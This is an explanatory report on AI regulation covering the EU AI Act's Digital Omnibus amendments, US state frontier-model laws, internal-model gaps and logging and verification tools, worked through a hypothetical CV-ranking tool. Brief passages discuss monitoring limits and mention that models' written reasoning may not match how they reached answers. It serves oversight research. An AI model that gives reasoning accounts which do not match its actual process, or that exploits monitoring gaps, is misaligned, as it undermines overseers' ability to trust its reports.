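The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for listed fields such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers employment, so most duties for the CV tool are still a year away.

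The amendment attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that firms would follow to show compliance, the national authorities, and the arrangements for assessing products. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would make compliance too expensive. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the Commission had proposed linking the start date to the readiness of the standards and other support, but the final text uses fixed dates. The standards may therefore still be unfinished when firms' duties begin.

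A high-risk system that is on the market before the deadline is exempt from the EU AI Act's high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. A firm that has lawfully sold one copy by then can keep selling identical copies under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but there is no such date for systems used by private employers.

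The software firm therefore has a reason to launch its CV tool before December 2027 and keep the design unchanged afterwards. It may not be able to avoid changes for long. If the laboratory retires the underlying model, moving the tool to a successor would probably count as a significant change. A regulator would need to know when the firm first sold the tool and what it had changed since, and the firm holds both records.

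The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency duties in Article 50 also kept their date of 2 August 2026. However, providers whose generative systems were already on sale had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

The amendment slightly weakened a duty already in force, although a reference guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, states that it rolled back nothing already in force. Since February 2025, firms had been required to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough for their work. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. A regulator can ask to see a training programme but can hardly penalise a firm because its staff learned little.

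The amendment made the Act stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break it if they use a system to make such material. Companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate images, so the duty begins at release.

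### What a provider must do before selling a high-risk system

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. The provider must repeat this process as new evidence comes in. The software firm might list unfair treatment of parents with career breaks as a risk, set a maximum gap in shortlisting rates, test the system on old applications and adjust its scoring formula. The Act doesn't set that maximum, so the firm has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An inspector who disagrees would have to show that the judgement was unreasonable.

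Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The documentation covers the design, data, test results and arrangements for human oversight, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and a new category of slightly larger firms, use a simplified form.

The provider must then carry out a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring systems do this themselves, while outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and enters the system in an EU database. For the CV tool, the first outsider to read the documentation could be an official investigating a complaint years after the first sale.

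The database at least helps a regulator find the duty-holder. A provider can argue that its system in a listed field isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow administrative task. The provider must still record its reasons and register the system, although the amendment has shortened the form. The software firm couldn't use this exemption because its tool profiles individuals, and the Act always treats profiling in a listed field as high-risk.

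### Evaluation duties for the largest models

Model providers have separate duties. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires them to document every general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source releases, and to tell integrators what the model can and can't do. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU's compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

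Article 55 requires evaluation of these models by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify the tests or a passing score.

Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must examine four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes a safety framework and, when it releases a model, gives the AI Office a detailed report on that model. Signatories normally have to involve outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

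Signatories to the Code define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The AI Office can therefore more easily check whether a company followed its own method than whether that method was strict enough. The Code is voluntary, and companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way. Signatories can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, but according to the 2026 amendment, such codes give no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach.

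### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and review evidence of how the system performs after sale. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template. The amendment replaced this with guidance and an optional template, due by 2 September 2027. Firms can fit the plan to their own organisation, but inspectors will find it harder to compare different firms' plans.

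Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted dates, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident, are:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

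A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The Code of Practice has a similar scale of deadlines for general-purpose models, plus a five-day deadline for serious security breaches such as the theft of a model's weights.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool would count. Such discrimination is hard to notice because a single parent's rejection looks ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. The employer has the files for that comparison, while the software firm has the main duty to report. The Act requires the employer, as deployer, to inform the software firm, as provider, of serious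 incidents it identifies, but an employer that never compares applicants will not identify the discrimination.

The amendment postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties. The postponement doesn't explicitly cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the definition isn't yet in operation, so they probably won't apply to any systems before December 2027.

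### When an integrator or employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this definition, which the Digital Omnibus did not change.

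For example, an employer that asks a general office chatbot to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system without writing any code. A regulator could then hold the employer responsible for documentation and tests it didn't know were required. The chatbot's supplier would have to help by handing over documentation, describing known weaknesses and giving technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and most suppliers will have good reason to include that restriction in their terms.

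A different rule applies to the underlying model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the laboratory used 6 × 10^25 operations. The software firm would become the model's provider only if its own training used more than 2 × 10^25, which is twice the amount above which a newly trained model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Fine-tuning at the 1% that Heim and Koessler described would use 6 × 10^23, about 3% of the amount needed to make the firm a provider. If a firm can't find out how much computation was used to train the original, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

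The Commission expected few modifications to reach this level. The rule is clear and protects small firms from a laboratory's duties, but computation is a poor guide to how much a change matters. The developers who altered Qwen 2's political answers used about 0.03% of the original training time, roughly a thousandth of the amount needed to reach the threshold. A firm could remove a model's safeguards with as little computation and not become the model's provider. Article 25 sets no minimum for computation, so a small change could still make the firm responsible for a high-risk system built on the model.

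### Who owes what for the CV tool

The laboratory already has to document its model and tell the software firm about the model's abilities and limitations. If the model is above the EU threshold, the laboratory must also test it for systemic risks. From December 2027, Article 25 will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the software firm needs to comply. This is a weaker version of Engler's proposal that developers hand over the model itself. Technical access might mean a test account with generous limits, or much less, depending on the software firm's bargaining power.

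A laboratory that refused to cooperate might not face the standard EU fine. The Act's original list of duties that carry a maximum fine of €15 million left out Article 25, so penalties for such a breach depended on national law. The amendment lets the AI Office fine any breach by the companies whose systems it supervises, but national authorities will supervise the CV tool because different companies built the model and the system.

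The software firm is the provider of the high-risk system because it develops the tool and sells it under its own name, whether or not it modifies the laboratory's model. It will be responsible for risk management, documentation, self-assessment, monitoring and incident reports, and for the combined effect of the model's summaries and the firm's scoring formula. This includes testing for the career-break problem. These obligations cover only versions of the tool that first go on sale, or change significantly, after the deadline.

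As the deployer, the employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the tool's role. Private employers generally don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies, firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and some insurance.

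An employer that wants to check its own results for bias may need sensitive data such as ethnicity or disability. The amendment now permits deployers to process such data for this purpose when no other data would do, but doesn't require anyone to run the check. Deployers must delete the data afterwards and can't pass it to other parties. The ban on sharing could make it hard for the software firm or an outside auditor to repeat the analysis.

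Until December 2027, the applicant has to rely mainly on older anti-discrimination laws and on data protection law. Those laws can penalise the employer for a biased decision, but they don't require the software firm to have the test file ready.

### California and New York

The two state laws would not help the applicant. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They apply only to a company that itself used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so they cover neither the software firm nor the employer. Both laws count operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, which settles part of the dispute about what to include.

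California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. Before or at release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but the law doesn't require any particular result.

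It does require the company to follow its own framework, whereas the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only a plan. If a company promises to run a named test before every release and skips it, that is a clear breach. A breach is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate testing", so companies have a reason to write vaguely. The attorney general can also penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

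The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final version. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*.

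The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's wording and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections. The law keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

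New York's main addition is a registration requirement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing its name, addresses, major owners and contacts. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened the portal in November. A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's law provided neither a registry of developers nor a dedicated enforcement unit.

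The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest laboratories. The AI Act's 3% would come to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Both state laws reserve these fines for large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report critical incidents, but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to report them.

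Illinois has since passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of publishing test results, but it doesn't solve the problem of companies leaving results out.

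### China, South Korea and Colorado

Under measures in force since August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people. A 2024 technical standard includes numerical targets, such as refusing at least 95% of test questions that the model should refuse. A public launch is easy to observe, and the regulator can stop a service that hasn't been filed. But the tests focus on content, including political content, so a filed model could still rank job applicants unfairly. The measures also exclude systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

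South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's. It covers "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan decisions, and requires operators to manage risks, arrange human oversight and tell users that AI is involved. Further safety duties can apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, Korean regulators rely mostly on guidance and orders to correct breaches.

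Colorado's 2024 law would require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and many deployers to write impact assessments. The delay of its start date to 30 June 2026 gave legislators another session to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is an unreliable guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

### Models used only inside the company that built them

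Many of these duties begin when a company sells a product or opens access to it. To examine models that companies keep for internal use, Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its Code, SB 53, RAISE and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025. They argue that internal models deserve attention because they often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, such as permission to change the company's code or start new training runs.

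Kwon and Casper found that all four are partly unclear about how they cover internal use. The federal bill would oblige developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the company. Both state laws require companies to have a framework that covers risks from internal use and to summarize those risks every three months. Companies must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word, so a company could run a model for months without a review if it regarded the work as an experiment.

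The AI Act contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The two exemptions therefore do not cover everything a laboratory does before release, although they may seem to on a quick reading.

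There is a good argument that the exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) don't cover models that a laboratory uses for its own daily work. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Once a laboratory's engineers rely on a model for their daily work, the company has arguably put it into service, so Article 2(8) no longer applies. Article 2(6) requires science to be the sole purpose, so it wouldn't apply either if the aim is to build better commercial models. Kwon and Casper consider this reading plausible but untested.

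The rules on general-purpose models raise a further problem because they refer only to placing a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory notes, fills the gap by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. However, it provides that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations, which favours covering them even when they are used only internally.

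A recital guides interpretation but can't create a duty by itself, so a company could still contest this. It could also point to the words "in the Union". If engineers in San Francisco use an unreleased model and nobody in Europe uses the system or its output, the AI Act may not apply. RAISE similarly covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

The second problem in Kwon and Casper's comparison is that the laws rely on assessments at particular moments, while internal systems can change daily. They describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The Code of Practice handles this better than a fixed timetable would because it calls for an update when abilities change materially.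 New tools or more inference compute can trigger an update, but the provider still decides whether the change is material.

Kwon and Casper's remaining concern is that regulators lack information about internal models. Customers, researchers and journalists constantly find problems in public models, but nobody outside the company uses an internal one, so a regulator may not know that it exists. The two state laws require summaries of risk assessments rather than the test data, and neither gives officials an independent way to verify the summaries. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and their reports may be the most likely way for a false summary to be exposed.

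For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the EU's AI Office to receive only the company's general framework, because the Code doesn't require the detailed report until a model is placed on the market. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should have to send the detailed report too. A company that follows the narrower reading would send much less, and the AI Office might not know what was missing.

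Their account of RAISE appeared in January 2026, before Hochul signed the amendments, but it cites provisions that match the final text and is still largely accurate. One difference from California matters more than they suggest, which is that New York's responsible office must agree before a developer replaces the three-month schedule for internal summaries with another reasonable one, while a California developer only has to notify the state. New York's final law also lets that office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could try to require each company to list its internal models, which registration doesn't do, but it would still rely on the company to provide a complete list.

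## What logs can prove, and how ready the technical tools are

Logging is the automatic recording of what a system did, when and with what inputs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be technically capable of logging throughout its life. The log must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial changes, providers monitor the system after sale, and deployers monitor it in use.

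### Who must keep the logs, and for how long

Article 12 governs design, so it applies to the software firm that provides the CV tool. Article 19 requires the software firm to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the employer, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" in both cases. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The software firm's instructions must also describe any built-in means for the employer to collect, store and interpret the logs.

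The requirement to keep technical documentation for ten years doesn't cover logs. Three years after a rejection, an inspector could therefore find documents explaining how the firm designed its tool but no record of what the tool did.

Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, an authority can demand the logs a provider controls if it gives reasons. Article 26 contains no equivalent rule for deployers, only a general duty to cooperate with authorities. That duty probably covers handing over logs, but an employer could dispute this.

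The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that identifies faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. Hiring tools have no such list, so a software firm might record only that its tool started, ranked 300 files and stopped without an error. That log would probably fall short of Article 12 because it would be nearly useless for detecting unfair rankings, but the inspector would have to show this.

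Article 19 doesn't cover the laboratory's records, because the laboratory supplies a component and isn't the provider of the hiring system. Yet the laboratory knows best which model answered a request. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option to retain nothing, while Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days. These logs may be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains. The software firm could ask for longer retention in its written agreement with the laboratory.

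### The unfinished standards

Technical standards should settle some of this. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act. Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that this division follows a 1991 cooperation agreement meant to keep international and European bodies from duplicating work.

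Neither was final when he wrote in June. The international text had reached its last draft stage, after voting on an earlier draft closed in February. The European text had just gone out to national standards bodies for comment. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. The drafters had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry for the earlier draft, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. If that date holds, firms will have less than six months to apply the standard before the hiring rules start in December 2027.

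The drafters have a lot of influence because they are deciding which events a hiring tool should record. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about the drafters' work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the international draft clause by clause. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would each trigger logging. Entries would include error details, the system's response to the error, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft offers a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format. Much of the logged information would suit an engineer looking for a malfunction, but a tool that unfairly ranks parents lower may do so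 without producing an error.

The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) indicates that the European draft requires firms to decide for themselves which events to log and to keep reassessing that choice. Two firms selling similar CV tools could therefore both follow the standards and keep logs that an inspector can't easily compare.

### A useful record of one hiring decision

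If the tool ranks a nurse with a three-year career break below the cut-off and a recruiter rejects her, a record with the following fields would let an investigator reconstruct most of what happened. The Act doesn't prescribe this list for hiring.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Applicant 4172, nursing post 88 | Whose application was it, and who were the competitors? |
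| Time | Ranked 09:14:07, rejected 09:31:20 | In what order did things happen? |
| Versions | Ranking tool 5.2, name and date of the laboratory's model, scoring settings 14 | Which software produced the result, and had it changed since the last test? |
| Input | The CV text as the tool received it | Did the tool read the right CV, and all of it? |
| Intermediate output | The model's summary of the CV | Did the summary omit or distort anything? |
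| Output | Score 58, cut-off 60, rank 212 of 300 | What did the tool recommend? |
| Human action | Recruiter 7 opened the CV for four seconds and rejected it, giving no reason | Did a person look at the application, and did they follow the tool? |

The intermediate output is easy to leave out, but it helps separate the laboratory's contribution from the software firm's. If the summary omitted the nurse's refresher course, the problem started with the model's output, but the scoring formula is the more likely cause if the summary was complete.

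The investigator could also run the same CV again with the career break removed. If the score rose from 58 to 66, that would be good evidence that she missed out on an interview because of the break. The investigator would need the old versions of the tool and the model, but the laboratory may have retired its model by then. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator would need to run both versions of the CV many times.

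To show a pattern across all applicants, the investigator would also need to know which of them were parents, and the log may not record that.

The fields also originate in different places. The laboratory knows the model version, the software firm has the summary and the score, and the employer's personnel system records what the recruiter did. Without a shared case number, someone would have to match these records by name and time.

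### How a chain of fingerprints exposes later edits

Whoever controls a log can usually change it. An employer facing a complaint might lower an applicant's logged score to make the rejection look justified.

A hash function makes such edits easier to detect. It turns a record of any length into a short string, called a hash or fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to write a second record that matches an existing fingerprint.

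To make a chain, the software puts the fingerprint of each entry into the next one. If H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of text, the fingerprints of three entries are:

h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2 + h1)
h3 = H(entry 3 + h2)

In the example below the fingerprints are invented and only four characters long. Those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
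|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, applicant 101, score 62, rejected | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:15, applicant 102, score 71, interview | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | 09:17, applicant 103, score 58, rejected | b904 | 2fa8 |

The cut-off is 60, so the rejection of applicant 101 looks odd. The employer tries to hide it:

1. It changes her score from 62 to 48. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes e3d0.
2. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain can see a mismatch.
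3. The employer replaces 7c1e with e3d0 in entry 2, whose own fingerprint becomes 51ab. It then puts 51ab into entry 3, whose fingerprint becomes 96c7.
4. The whole chain is consistent again, and the false score looks original.

Software can recalculate a long chain very quickly, so a chain that only the employer holds proves little against the employer. An inspector can detect the edit only if an outsider, such as a regulator or a timestamping service, received the last fingerprint, 2fa8, before the change. The outsider doesn't need to see the log. When the inspector later obtains the edited log and calculates its last fingerprint, the result is 96c7 instead of 2fa8.

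If the employer lodges a fingerprint every evening, it can still alter that day's entries until then. A mismatch also doesn't show which entry changed, though daily fingerprints narrow it down to one day's entries.

The chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If somebody switches off logging while the tool ranks applicant 104, the chain continues with applicant 105 and every fingerprint is still valid. The chain also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, such as one stating that a recruiter read a CV that nobody opened.

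Missing entries can be found only by comparing the log with another record. The job board may have a count of applicants. The laboratory's bill may also help, because the four large suppliers in Ansari's study all measure usage request by request. If the laboratory charged for 340 summaries and the log contains 300, the software firm has to explain the other 40. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the tool resending failed requests.

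Article 12 doesn't mention fingerprints or outside deposits. The protections that VDE describes in the international draft are secure backups and rules on who may read, write or delete entries. These protections should work well against a hacker or a careless employee, but less well against a company whose management wants the log changed.

### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Most of Ansari's September 2026 paper is about which tools for supervising AI at the inference stage already exist. It looks at twenty. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict the system, for example by filtering its output or cutting off a customer. Each gets one of four ratings:

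- Currently deployable: a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up.
- Requires R&D: important parts are missing, and the work may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty are currently deployable in this sense. They include all seven restrictions, four of the six monitoring tools and four of the seven verification tools.

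A distrustful regulator would most want the other three verification tools. The first runs the model inside a sealed area of a chip that can certify which software it is running, and Ansari rates it near-term. The second is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Researchers have managed this for small models, but the largest would require far too much computation. The third is a certificate attached to each output, tying it to the input and the model. Ansari puts the second and third in the R&D category. Until something like them is available, the software firm has no independent way to check the model version in the CV record, which is only what the laboratory reported.

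"Currently deployable" is also a generous label. It covers tools that log which documents a model retrieved, yet Ansari considers twelve kinds of adversary and doesn't rate these tools adequate against any of them. It also covers reports of a model's test results, although the developer writes the report and nobody else certifies it.

As a check, a second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five. They differed by one step on signed records of an agent's actions and on reading a model's written reasoning, and the second rater was more cautious both times. Using the second rater's scores for those two would reduce the fifteen to thirteen. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. This version of kappa treats a one-step difference as minor,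 while the version that counts every disagreement equally gives 0.53. The paper acknowledges that seven items are too few to estimate either figure precisely, and only one person rated the other thirteen mechanisms.

The most important finding for enforcement is that the fifteen tools are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The twelve kinds of adversary combine three levels of skill with four roles: developer, deployer or integrator, end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, but controls on the supplier's platform may survive.

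This assumption is awkward for a regulator because the deployer is often the company under investigation. It is less damaging in ordinary cases, since most employers aren't highly skilled adversaries and many will keep decent records if the tool creates them automatically. The tools are therefore better suited to catching carelessness than deliberate concealment.

The ratings come mainly from research papers and from what suppliers say about their own products. The evidence covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more lightly, based on documents saved on 22 May 2026. The ratings exclude open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Documentation can show that a feature is on sale, but not how many customers switch it on, whether the resulting logs are complete, or whether an inspector could understand them.

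Some of Google's audit logs are always on, but customers must separately enable those that record access to data. Request logging for other companies' models works only over a regional connection, so a software firm using the global one doesn't get it. Documents also go out of date. OpenAI's evaluation platform, one of the products behind the rating for test reports, was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. A field test that asked employers for the records of a hundred real rejections would be more informative.

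### Agents that work across several companies

An AI agent can carry out a task in many steps, using other companies' services. Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a nursing post. The agent collects applications from a job board, sends the CVs to the laboratory's model, orders background checks from another firm, and sends rejections through an email service. One applicant is rejected because her background check matched her to a different person with the same name.

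Each company may have logged its own part perfectly. The background-check firm has a record of a search from a customer's account, and the email service has a record of a message. To connect them, an investigator needs a task number included in every request, an identifier for the agent and its version, and a record of who authorised the agent to do what. The suppliers in Ansari's study identify the customer's account, which may not be enough to identify the agent when a company runs fifty agents from one account.

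Anthropic and Google already sign parts of an agent's record. When a customer's software sends a model's earlier reasoning back to the supplier, the signature lets the supplier check that nobody has altered it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that a tool request has the right structure but doesn't sign it, and Amazon keeps audit logs without signing individual requests. These signatures work between a supplier and its own customer, so they don't let the background-check firm, or a regulator, confirm independently who asked for the search.

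The missing piece is a verifiable record of delegation, showing that this employer authorised this agent to order this check. Ansari considered including such records among the mechanisms but left them out after finding at most one academic source on them and no supplier offering them.

A log of the agent's written reasoning may not be strong evidence, because models sometimes give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Suppliers also disclose different amounts of this reasoning. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, OpenAI returns only summaries, and Google's programming interface returns only the signature. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead but shouldn't treat it as an account of why the applicant lost the job.

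The AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk systems, so it would cover the ranking tool but not the email service. Article 25's written agreements could partly fill this gap, because they also cover suppliers of tools and services that go into a high-risk system. The software firm would have to ask for matching identifiers before anything went wrong.

### Privacy and cost

The logs most useful to an investigator are often the most intrusive. The nurse's record contains her full CV, perhaps with hints about her health or family, and shows how long a recruiter spent on each application. EU data protection law limits firms to the personal data they need for a purpose and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act generally leaves that law in place, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise. An employer could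 therefore have to justify deleting some logs and keeping others to two different authorities.

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs does, and that the law here is less developed than the technology. OpenAI's zero-retention option, for example, protects the people in the data but also removes evidence that might have helped them.

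Deletion is also a problem for a chain of fingerprints, because removing one entry breaks the link to the next. The usual solution is to keep the CV in a separate file and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the employer can later delete the CV without breaking the chain. The employer should also mix a random number into each fingerprint and delete that number with the CV. Otherwise somebody could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against the fingerprint. After the deletion, an investigator can still show that a record existed at 09:14 but can't read it or run the CV again.

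A more careful design would keep different fields for different periods. Versions, scores and times reveal much less about an applicant than a CV does, so an employer might justify keeping them longer. Legislators could set the retention period to match the time applicants have to bring a claim.

Storage is a small part of the cost of logging. If the record of each application, including the CV text and its summary, takes up 20 kilobytes, an employer with 50,000 applications a year produces about one gigabyte of records annually. Connecting the software firm's records to the employer's, securing them and answering requests from applicants and inspectors will take more money and staff time. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not set lighter requirements for small firms. Agents are more expensive to log because a single task may involve hundreds of steps and long passages of text.

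### Compliance evidence that software can read

Even good records are slow to inspect if every company uses its own format. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose adapting OSCAL, a NIST format that cloud companies use to document their security for the American government. They add 16 properties for AI, including the measure a firm is testing, the limit it has set, the risk the limit addresses and the reason for choosing it. Software runs the checks while the model trains and writes the results to a file that other programs can read. Depending on the setting, a failed check produces a log entry, sends a warning or stops the process.

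The researchers tried this on a medical imaging system and on a credit-scoring model built from 1,000 sample records. The credit model went through five checks. In the training data, the approval ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software recorded a failure and opened a task to fix it. The researchers then adjusted the data to reduce the gap between men and women. That gap fell to 0.012, but the age problem remained. An inspector who opened the file could see all of this without relying on the firm's summary.

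The format doesn't show whether the firm chose the right test. The gender check on the training data passed, with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. The paper's breakdown by group gives 0.787, which would have failed. A machine-readable file can contain either number, so an auditor would still have to ask how the firm calculated it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also cite cost savings of 40% to 70% from compliance software, but that figure isn't about AI logs.

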